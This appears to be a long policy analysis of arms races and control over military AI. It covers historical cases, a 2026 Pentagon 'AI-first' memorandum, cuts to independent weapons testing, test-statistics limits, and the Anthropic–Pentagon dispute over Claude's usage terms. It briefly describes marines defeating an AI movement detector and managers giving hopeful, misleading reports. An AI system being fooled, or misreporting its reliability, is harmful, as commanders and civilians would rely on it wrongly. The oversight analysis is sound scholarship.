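Belfield and Ruhl's account of the missile gap relies on Daniel Ellsberg, a former RAND analyst who advised the White House. Ellsberg wrote that a 1961 intelligence estimate credited the Soviet Union with "exactly four" intercontinental missiles when the United States had about forty. The declassified estimate from September 1961 gives a range of 10 to 25 launchers, but the United States was ahead by either figure. Analysts in the US Army and Navy had doubted the gap, but those who believed in it sidelined them, and officials kept the real numbers secret for years.

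Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no missile gap. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. As with the German bomb, correcting the false belief did not stop the programme it had helped to justify.

Belfield and Ruhl think the scare also reduced control, by speeding up the deployment of missiles that leave a president only minutes to respond to a warning. If so, misjudging a rival can lead a government to build forces that it has less time to supervise, which is relevant to step 2. But Belfield and Ruhl probably overstate the scare's effect. The Soviet Union had flown an intercontinental missile in 1957, and both countries would have had large numbers of them before long even without the scare.

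Some historians and strategists doubt that the superpowers were simply reacting to each other. *Is There A (New) Strategic Arms Race?* (Trachtenberg, 2020) cites Albert Wohlstetter, who in the 1970s disputed that the United States had driven the competition, and Colin Gray, who stressed each country's own reasons for arming. If they are right, rivalry may explain less of a government's haste than its speeches imply. This matters for step 1, which is specifically about rivalry.

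The fake fly-past has a counterpart in AI. Belfield and Ruhl quote the engineer Missy Cummings, who points out that a state can fairly easily fake progress in AI, and that its rivals may then spend heavily trying to match something unachievable. A staged film of a drone swarm might persuade a rival's defence ministry that its own swarm programme is behind and that it has no time for another year of trials.

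The naval race between Britain and Germany involved a misjudgement on the German side too. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz thought that even if Germany's fleet couldn't beat the Royal Navy, it could be strong enough that Britain would make concessions rather than risk a fight. Instead, Britain built faster and drew closer to France and Russia. After the naval scare of 1909, it ordered eight large warships in a year when the government had first planned four.

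The naval race did not lead directly to war. Holger Herwig writes in *War*, the opening chapter of a history of the 1914 campaign, that the race had subsided by 1914 because Berlin had run out of money. In May of that year, a senior British diplomat wrote that he had not seen "such calm waters" since joining the Foreign Office. People who cite the naval race as proof that arms races cause wars therefore have to rely on its indirect effects, such as the suspicion of Germany that it left behind.

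The Battle of Jutland in 1916 provides one good example of misjudged control. Three British battlecruisers blew up, killing more than 3,000 men. Many historians largely blame the way crews handled ammunition. To fire faster, they left open the doors that should have kept flames out of the magazines, and stacked explosive charges near the guns. The ships had protection on paper that their crews had given up in practice, a distinction Chin and colleagues draw for organisations in general. The British had trained for rapid fire because they expected it to beat the Germans, so rivalry plausibly contributed (step 1), and commanders didn't grasp the danger until the ships exploded (step 4). The German navy had nearly lost the battlecruiser *Seydlitz* to a similar fire in 1915 and had tightened its procedures afterwards.

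### The timetables of 1914

The mobilisation plans of 1914 are the closest historical parallel to handing decisions to a machine. As the historian Francis Gavin explains in *Crisis Instability and Preemption*, a chapter in a book on cyber conflict, the armies of continental Europe consisted largely of reservists, whom governments had to call up and send to the frontier by rail. A country that finished first could attack while its enemy was still assembling. Germany expected to fight both France and Russia, and planned to defeat France quickly before Russia, which mobilised more slowly, was ready. It therefore couldn't wait long once Russia began mobilising. Each country's mobilisation put pressure on others to start theirs, and the movements were hard to alter once they had begun.

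In the strongest version of this account, the plans took the decision away from the statesmen. Ham's *War by train timetable* recounts the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that railway timetables "imposed" war on Europe's leaders. An article in the New York Review of Books quotes a Russian general of the time who said that once someone pressed the button, the state would work like a clock, with "no going back". It compares this with American and Soviet plans for nuclear war.

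Danzig uses 1914 to show how a technological system that its operators don't fully understand can run out of control. In Breaking Defense's account, Kaiser Wilhelm II asked whether he could fight Russia without also fighting France, and his generals told him he could not, because changing the plan would throw the army into chaos.

Leaders seem to have kept some control during that episode. On 1 August, the German ambassador in London reported, wrongly, that Britain might keep France neutral. The Kaiser told Helmuth von Moltke, his chief of staff, to send the army east instead, and ordered a halt to the planned advance into Luxembourg. Moltke said that redirecting the army was impossible, but the advance stopped for several hours. It resumed that night because London had made clear there was no such offer. The Tsar had also cancelled his general mobilisation on the evening of 29 July, before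 ordering it again the next day.

Many historians now give politics more weight than timetables. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* notes that in the last days of the crisis, leaders gave up some of the military advantage of a sudden strike to present the war as defensive. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border to avoid an incident. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, writes that the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, took a "calculated risk" by backing a local war between Austria-Hungary and Serbia that he knew might spread. A contribution to a 2017 forum run by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of international historians, adds that moving towards the brink was part of the bargaining, since the danger of war pushed governments to compromise. Gavin concludes that "Railways did not cause World War I", and that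 underlying political rivalries did.

On this evidence, leaders could still stop the trains, but they lacked alternatives to the plan. The German general staff had stopped updating its plan for a war against Russia alone in 1913, and the Kaiser seems not to have understood the consequences until he asked for such a plan. That supports step 4. Moltke may also have been wrong about his own railways. In 1925 Hermann von Staab, a general who had worked on them, published a book arguing that much of the army could have gone east. If Staab was right, Moltke had more control than he thought, and his mistake ruled out an option just as a rigid timetable would have.

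Bethmann took a calculated risk only in the sense that he knew a larger war was possible. Jarausch attributes the gamble's failure to Russia's general mobilisation, pressure from Germany's own army to invade Belgium, and Britain's entry into the war. A government today could similarly accept the risk of a limited drone campaign without knowing how far its own automated defences would narrow its choices once the other side responded.

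Breaking Defense suggests that AI software might revise a complicated war plan quickly enough to give a leader the option the Kaiser wanted, but it might also produce a plan that nobody understands. Gavin draws a lesson for cyber weapons from the institutions of 1914. Railways had shortened the time for decisions, but governments had few ways to share information with their allies or even between their own civilian and military branches. He thinks bodies like today's National Security Council might have kept the crisis from becoming a world war, even if they couldn't have removed the rivalries behind it.

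### Optimism about new weapons

The generals of 1914 also misjudged what their weapons would do. Van Evera (1984), in *Cult of the Offensive*, argues that European leaders believed in the power of attack, and that most of them overlooked public evidence from the Boer War, the Russo-Japanese War and other wars that modern defences were strong.

In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), Stanford researcher Herbert Lin argues that American officials tend to expect too much of a new technology in the short run, and gives several reasons. People demand less evidence for results they want to believe. Officers work in a "can-do" culture that discourages doubts. Programme managers tend to write hopeful reports because they know their projects may lose funding to others if they are candid about problems.

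That last reason explains how step 4 could happen. A manager who knows that a drone often loses its data link, but reports that the trials are going well, misleads the minister. If she has persuaded herself that bad weather caused the failures, she and the minister are both mistaken. Lin notes that outsiders usually can't tell these cases apart. But they need different remedies, since protecting people who report bad news helps only when someone has recognised that the news is bad.

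His clearest example of an arms race causing misjudgement is MIRV, a technology that lets one missile carry several warheads to separate targets. The United States deployed it in the early 1970s, and American officials assumed their lead in miniaturisation would last a generation. The Soviet Union soon developed its own version and put it on larger missiles that could carry more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, which gave both a reason to fire first in a crisis. American leaders understood how their weapon worked but misjudged the competition it would start. Their missiles still worked as commanded, but the leaders had less control over the outcome of an emergency because they had less time and freedom to decide.

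Many of Lin's other cases support a weaker conclusion. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on an electromagnetic gun and cancelled it in 2021. The Army spent at least $19 billion on Future Combat Systems, a network of vehicles, drones and sensors, before that was cancelled too. Officials were too optimistic about both programmes, but they discovered their mistake before relying on either in a war. The programmes wasted money but didn't leave the country with weapons it couldn't control. The competition that encouraged the optimism was also partly domestic, since the services were competing with each other for funding.

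Lin's AI examples are closer to the question of control. Engineers trained one experimental algorithm to find surface-to-surface missiles using images of a single missile seen at an angle. When they tested it on several missiles seen from almost directly above, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence in its wrong answers. A commander who trusted that figure would misjudge the system's reliability. In another test, marines got past a system trained to recognise human movement by hiding under cardboard boxes, holding up a small tree or somersaulting. Testers discovered the problem in both cases, which is a good argument for testing but doesn't show that anyone fielded the systems in that state.

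Optimism about new military technology is also sometimes justified. Satellite navigation faced serious doubts in the 1970s, and American forces now worry about depending on it too much. Lin lists some successful military uses of AI, including software that makes missile-warning satellites more sensitive and a system that predicts failures in more than 3,000 aircraft. He recommends independent technical reviews, red teams and spending that increases only as a programme demonstrates progress. These recommendations overlap with Danzig's, though Danzig worries mainly that owners will lose control of their weapons, while Lin's main concern is that the weapons will perform worse than expected.

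### Rivals who limited weapons or made them safer

Arms races have also led to agreements. In 1922, Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their battleships, a few years after Britain's naval race with Germany. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and restricted missile defences in 1972. *Rethinking the Unthinkable*, a 2019 paper on arms control, traces the reasoning behind such agreements to Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin, who argued in 1961 that enemies could cooperate out of self-interest to reduce the risk of war, the damage it would do and the cost of preparing for it. In their view, the enemies didn't have to trust each other or settle their political quarrel first.

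Danzig considers nuclear arms control a success on balance. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, though many experts in the 1960s expected dozens. But *Notes on Atomic Obsession (2009)*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that looks for lessons for AI, supports the political scientist John Mueller's view that nuclear weapons spread slowly at least partly because they have surprisingly little military use. Drones and targeting software are useful every day in current wars, so armed forces will probably be much more reluctant to give them up.

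Rivalry did not always lead to careless engineering either. In the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, the safety engineer Nancy Leveson says that false alarms in nuclear command systems never led to a loss, and credits the "very conservative engineering approach" of their designers. This counts against step 1, because those systems controlled the most dangerous weapons in the most intense rivalry of the century. The record of the bombs themselves is less reassuring, since declassified reports published by the National Security Archive confirm that a single switch in its safe position prevented a catastrophe when an American bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. Leveson fears that designers of future command systems will be tempted to use newer and less trustworthy techniques.

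Attempts at arms control have also failed. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (2022) describes the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after 1945 to bring atomic energy under international control, which Moscow rejected. The Soviet Union later signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons, then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them. The 1922 treaty was easier to check because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that foreigners can watch. A biological weapons programme can look like medical research, and military software can look like any other software.

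### How far the analogies hold for AI

Photographs from spy planes and satellites eventually settled the arguments over Soviet bombers and missiles, but no photograph could show how well a rival's targeting software works. Gavin similarly notes that anyone could count a country's tracks and trains in 1914, but that measuring a cyber capability before someone uses it is extraordinarily difficult. A false belief about the AI in a rival's drones could therefore last longer than the belief in a missile gap did, even if analysts could count the drones.

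A nuclear bomb doesn't choose its target or advise the president on whether to use it. Leaders who control when and where a bomb goes off have most of the control they need. An AI system may select the target or supply the information a person uses to select it, so leaders can keep formal authority over every strike and still misunderstand what they are authorising. Breaking Defense adds that nuclear weapons can't copy themselves or change their own code. But software is easier to control in other ways. Engineers can correct every copy of a faulty program after one accident, and can build in an expiry date, as the makers of the Stuxnet computer worm did.

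The US government ran the Manhattan Project, hired its scientists and owned the bombs, whereas private companies now develop much of the technology for military AI and drones. Lin describes a new group of defence firms that invest their own capital, deliver an early version quickly and promise to improve it with software updates. This approach could help a government discover faults sooner, because the firms update products in response to use in the field. It could also leave ministers more dependent on a seller's account of what the product does. Lin notes that military certification and testing slow these firms down, and officials worried about a rival may be tempted to remove those checks.

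The most serious weakness of the analogies is how people choose them. People remember July 1914 because it ended in catastrophe. Gavin lists earlier crises in 1905–06, 1908–09 and 1911, and the Balkan Wars of 1912–13, none of which led to war between the great powers, although the railways and mobilisation plans already existed. In the winter of 1912–13, Austria-Hungary and Russia strengthened their forces near their shared border and then stood down. Such a system can still be dangerous, but mobilisation timetables can't fully explain why the July 1914 crisis led to war when the earlier ones didn't.

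The same bias affects the cases about misjudged rivals. People study the missile gap because the fear was false. They pay less attention to accurate warnings, such as those about German rearmament in the 1930s, when the countries that armed late suffered heavily for it. A few famous errors can show that experts sometimes imagine a race, but they are very weak evidence of how often this happens. Belfield and Ruhl's reassurance that the United States was well ahead of China in AI is from 2022, so it can't establish how close the two countries are now.

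Historians also revise their accounts, and the people who borrow those accounts often don't notice. Gavin complains that many scholars of international relations still build on interpretations of 1914 that historians have since challenged. Yet even a doubtful analogy can make leaders more careful. The July crisis troubled President Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He had read Barbara Tuchman's book about 1914 and did not want to stumble into a war in the same way.

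## American orders for speed and the dispute with AI companies

Some of the orders behind the current American buildup are already public, whereas historians waited decades for the papers that showed what leaders in earlier arms races believed. These orders are good evidence of what officials demanded and how they justified it, but much weaker evidence of what testers and commanders then did.

The central document is a six-page memorandum that Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, signed on 9 January 2026. It was one of three his department issued that day to set an "AI-first" agenda, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

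### The January 2026 memorandum

In *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth writes that military AI will be "a race for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". The public text never names China, but he gives rivalry as the reason for haste, the motive that step 1 requires.

He ordered seven projects with "aggressive timelines". One of them, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for battle management, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it). Open Arsenal is meant to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years", and GenAI.mil gives the department's three million staff access to commercial AI models. Each project had six months to give its users a demonstration.

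Several of his orders affect how much proof the department will require before it fields a system. Its Chief Digital and AI Office must arrange with suppliers to make the newest models deployable within 30 days of public release, and buyers must treat this as a primary criterion. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. Officials had 180 days to add "any lawful use" terms to contracts for AI services, so that suppliers could not forbid lawful military applications.

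Hegseth wants to eliminate "blockers to data sharing, Authorizations to Operate (ATOs), test and evaluation and certification", along with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding". The word "other" suggests that he counts testing itself as a blocker. But he may only mean that programmes should finish their tests sooner, since the same list includes data sharing, which he wants more of. Under either reading, an official could cite the sentence to justify skipping a test.

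Hegseth also tells the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", a term he doesn't define. If he means what AI researchers mean, he has decided to field systems that may not behave as their users intend. But elsewhere in the memorandum he uses "aligned" and "aligns" for orders that fit the president's AI plan and guidance that fits his own directives, so he could mean that the services shouldn't wait until every office agrees. The researchers' meaning seems more likely because he is weighing risks in a passage about AI, but the wording is ambiguous.

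On that more likely reading, he has knowingly accepted a risk, but he does not estimate either of the two risks he ranks. His only claim about reliability is that new models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day", for which he offers no evidence.

The department has a reasonable case for speed. Commercial models improve within months, so a model that spent two years in review would be obsolete by the time soldiers received it, and possibly less reliable than its replacement. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, thinks the department has historically used too little AI. Hegseth wants feedback from operators "within days not years", and use in the field exposes faults that nobody thought to test for. If an enemy changes its jamming every few weeks,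 the results of a year-long trial will be out of date when it ends.

This argument works well for mistakes that are common and do little harm. Clerks will soon notice if a model misreads one supply request in fifty, but soldiers may use a battle-management agent for years before they find out that it mistakes a retreat for an attack once in ten thousand cases.

The reports Hegseth requested bear on step 4, in which leaders do not learn of a gap in their control. Each month the deputy secretary receives figures on how quickly the projects deploy and update their systems. The AI office ranks a wider group of projects "by speed and impact", and future funding depends mainly on how much people use a system and its effect on missions. Hegseth did not ask for a count of errors, or of the times an operator had to step in. Herbert Lin's point about programme managers who fear for their budgets applies,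 since a manager who delays a release to fix a fault will fall in a ranking by speed.

The pressure continued in early December 2026. Two months after Hegseth proposed the new Autonomous Warfare Command, the leaders of the project behind it set near-term deadlines for the command, Vincent reported.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

Hegseth did not repeal Directive 3000.09, the main American safeguard on autonomous weapons. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), as the directive is titled, aims to "minimize the probability and consequences" of failures that could lead to unintended engagements. It requires developers to test weapons realistically and to retest them after changes to check that the safety features still work. It also requires controls that trained operators can readily understand, with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials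 must approve most lethal autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, although the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

The directive does not ban any particular weapon, as a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense when the department revised it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called it an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive applies to weapon systems, so a program that ranks targets for an officer can fall outside it. So can much of the software Hegseth ordered in January, including planning agents and chatbots for staff.

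The directive is department policy rather than statute, and the memorandum does not exempt it. On a plain reading, the Barrier Removal Board could therefore waive parts of it. Congress has only required the secretary to report changes to the directive.

President Trump's NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. CSIS notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Just Security described the update as pending in late July. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the 2023 text still appears to be in force. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring thought the revision might radically change the American approach. Annual reviews could help the rules keep up with the technology, but they also give officials a yearly opportunity to relax the rules.

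### What happened to the independent testers

Congress created the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun failed its tests. Its staff oversee the armed forces' weapons tests and report to the secretary and Congress. An office like this can prevent step 4 because its director does not depend on the success of any one weapon programme.

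On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered a reorganisation that cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. People had filled 106 of the 126, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives a breakdown in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026):

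| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The rows for May add up to 89, so they evidently leave out some of the 126 posts. The later columns add up to 30 and 45, so the office had regained 15 posts by January 2026, mostly in space and cyber and only one in land warfare. Accounts of the cut from 126 to 30 leave out this recovery.

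The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Some left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. Even with the shorter list, there were about four programmes for each authorised civilian post in January 2026, up from about two before the cuts.

Oversight is weakest for fast-track programmes. The Pentagon's "middle tier of acquisition" lets the services skip some of the usual steps to field equipment quickly. According to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the testing office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such programmes in February 2026, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand this work. The office's staff told GAO that the services might use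 the fast track to avoid certain tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law needs to explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

The reorganisation ended the contract with the nonprofit that managed the office's test data, and staff lost access to the data for about two months. In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026), lawmakers complained to Hegseth that the department had removed the testing office's unclassified annual reports from its website and that Hegseth still had not produced an analysis to justify the cuts.

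Hegseth said the cuts were meant to remove redundant work, save more than $300 million a year and get the best systems to troops quickly. The Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in the internal review. Domestic politics and a desire to save money may therefore explain the cuts just as well as foreign rivalry does, so the cuts are weaker evidence for step 1.

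They are better evidence for step 4, though not conclusive. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, and DOT&E said in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that it had continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations. The warning that weapons may reach troops with undocumented faults comes mainly from the remaining staff, who have an interest in a larger office. But they also know the work best, and they told GAO they were covering more programmes, some in fields where they lacked expertise.

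### What a clean test record proves

Even a well-staffed testing office can learn only so much from trials. Suppose a weapon fails on each mission with probability *p*, independently of its other missions. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean run, testers working to the usual 95% confidence level can rule out any failure rate that would have produced such a run less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is the one for which

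(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

After 300 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1%, so a weapon that never failed in testing could still fail about 100 times in 10,000 missions. It may well be much more reliable, but the trials alone can't show that. Testers would need about 30,000 clean trials to lower the limit to one failure in 10,000 missions. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

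These figures apply only to the conditions tested. Suppose all 300 trials took place without jamming, but a fifth of wartime missions will face it. The trials then put no upper limit on the failure rate under jamming. If the weapon always failed when jammed and failed 1% of the time otherwise, it would fail on about 21% of missions. A minister who was honestly briefed, but saw only the clean test record, could underestimate the failure rate by a factor of twenty.

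Replacing the model creates a similar gap. When engineers change a few lines of ordinary software, they can often identify the functions affected and retest them. Training a new language model can alter its behaviour in ways nobody planned. Test results from the old model then apply to the new one only as far as testers can show that the two behave in the same way. Under the 30-day target, a team running ten physical trials a day could complete 300 before a new model reached the troops.

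The number of trials is a smaller problem for written tasks, because testers can put 30,000 prompts to a language model in a day. But they still have to determine whether the prompts resemble those of a real war, and whether anyone can tell a good answer from a plausible bad one. Engineers can also use simulations and tests of separate components, so a weapon's record on the range is never the only evidence. Someone has to check that the simulator resembles a battlefield, however, and independent testers are the obvious choice.

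### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic fell out with the Pentagon in 2026 over limits on how the military could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The main record of the dispute is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon had not treated these terms as a security risk, and had cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting.

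That autumn, as the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the same two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Michael that the company's training and testing didn't show that Claude could safely do either job. He thought existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. He said the company based the limits on its knowledge of its models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". Its objection was also partly moral, since Anthropic said that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

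The Pentagon's main argument, as Hegseth put it, was that no supplier could have a veto over military operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders proposed in December that officials call the company in real time if they needed an exception. If that is accurate, his alarm was understandable, because a commander under attack can't wait for a company to respond. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a real operation, though Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

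The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either of the disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore more about whether a supplier could prohibit those uses in a contract than about an actual weapon.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act, which he said could compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

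About an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave departments like the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The following morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

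Michael had set out the technical case for the designation in a four-page memorandum. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party". But the evidence before Judge Lin showed that Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model on prompts that imitate real tasks before it enters use. The government's lawyers eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

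If Michael believed his own memorandum, a senior official responsible for military technology was wrong about who controlled a system his department already used. He would have underestimated the Pentagon's control, whereas the usual worry is that governments overestimate theirs. Judge Lin doubted that the fear was genuine. She concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising the government.

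### Two courts and the present position

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because the government had used two laws. On 27 August, Judge Lin ruled for the company on most of its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it a fair process. She also found that Hegseth's designation under a 2010 procurement law was arbitrary, but stressed that the Pentagon is free to choose another supplier. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

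On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a separate exclusion under a 2018 law on supply-chain security. The judges found, by two votes to one, "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a risk, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). The majority considered it the secretary's job to balance the risks of a new technology, according to the case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

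The judges' questions in May help explain the split. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, as saying "the model is still unpredictable". Judge Karen Henderson, who later dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach".

Unpredictability was also one of Anthropic's reasons for continuing to prohibit the Pentagon from using Claude for certain tasks. The Pentagon concluded instead that it should not use Anthropic as a supplier. Changing suppliers makes sense if the danger is sabotage, but it does little to prevent unintentional errors, because the replacement will be another language model with similar weaknesses.

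The Pentagon can currently keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Judge Lin's order blocks the wider ban. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The court had not decided whether to do so by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that it probably would.

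The government has continued to work with Anthropic despite calling it a threat. Anthropic briefed officials on its Mythos model in the spring, and news reports in the court record say that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying the model.

### Pressure on suppliers

OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement included prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance and a principle of human responsibility for the use of force, and that law and Pentagon policy already reflected both. In a leaked message to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater", though as the head of a rival company he was not a neutral judge. But if the limits on OpenAI's models do follow department policy, a revision of Directive 3000.09 could loosen them without changing the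 contract.

Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He was negotiating, and his claim doesn't establish what those suppliers' contracts contain. Even before the dispute became public, the Pentagon was planning to put Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks, as Annett and Giordano noted.

The episode resembles the racing models, in which a cautious team can lose to a competitor close behind. Anthropic insisted on a limit, and a rival announced a deal the same day. However, Anthropic did not drop the limit, and the government still wanted its newest AI model. This suggests that a firm with a much better product can be more cautious, like a team with a long lead in the basic race.

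The role of foreign rivalry is less clear in this case. Hegseth ordered "any lawful use" terms in a memorandum about winning a race, but his later complaints were mostly about authority and loyalty. Michael also cited the "active military operations" then under way. A government with no rival in AI might still object to a supplier's restrictions on its armed forces.

Amodei told Secretary Hegseth directly that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, so a warning did reach the top, which counts against step 4 in this instance. The dispute's effect on other companies may be worse. An engineer at another supplier who finds a similar weakness now knows that her employer could lose much more than one contract by making an issue of it. In June, NSPM-11 extended the pressure to intelligence agencies by ordering officials to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit the government's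 use of their products, according to Crowell & Moring. Companies can still report a fault without demanding a restriction, but some may decide it is safer to say nothing.

People in the industry evidently felt threatened. Employees of OpenAI supported Anthropic's request to suspend the designation, according to a court filing by Anthropic (2026). Trade associations also backed the company in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026).

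### Who should set the limits

The government's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, argued in April that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", as MeriTalk reported. Another supplier might impose a prohibition that people who like Anthropic's two would oppose, such as a ban on using its model to defend a particular ally. Amodei himself accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

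A weapon's maker often knows more than the military about whether it works, which is a separate question from whether to use it. A jet engine maker, for example, tells the air force the temperature above which its engines may fail. A commander may exceed that limit in an emergency and answer for the result, but the air force would be foolish to punish the company for stating it. Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons was partly this kind of warning. Its objection to mass surveillance depended more on its views about law and democracy, on which a company has no special authority, although it is still free to refuse to sell.

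A contractual prohibition is also a weak means of control. Anthropic couldn't enforce its terms technically or see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it depended on the Pentagon to comply. The company's red lines didn't physically prevent Claude from guiding a weapon, although a member of the public could have thought they did.

Independent testers could settle some of the factual disagreement by measuring how often a model fails at a proposed task and reporting the results to the secretary and Congress. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, was created for that role but now has far fewer staff. Congress could also write limits on autonomous weapons into law, which would bind the Pentagon regardless of which company supplied the model. The current requirement for human judgment over the use of force comes from a directive that the Pentagon can rewrite.

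## China's buildup and the pledges of human control

Lawsuits and audits have made public much of the American argument about speed, but outsiders have far less information about China. Its armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), answer to the Communist Party, and no public auditor reports on their weapons. Foreign analysts rely on purchasing notices, military journals, state television and the equipment the PLA chooses to display. These sources reveal much more about what the PLA wants than about which of its systems work.

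### Drones, swarms and planning software

Chinese strategists divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanisation supplies vehicles and aircraft, "informatisation" connects them through sensors and networks, and "intelligentisation" adds AI to planning and fighting. In its 2019 defence white paper, the government described intelligent warfare as "on the horizon". In October 2022 Xi Jinping told the party congress to speed up work on unmanned and intelligent forces. Yuan (2026), in a study of Chinese views on military AI, notes that the PLA has made 2035 an important target date.

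Purchasing records give a rough idea of the buildup's scale. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), Cole McFaul and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) counted 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 across 1,560 organisations. An earlier CSET study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), estimated from a much smaller set of contracts that the PLA was spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Both studies miss classified purchases, and a contract for "AI" may pay for anything from a targeting system to a program that drafts reports.

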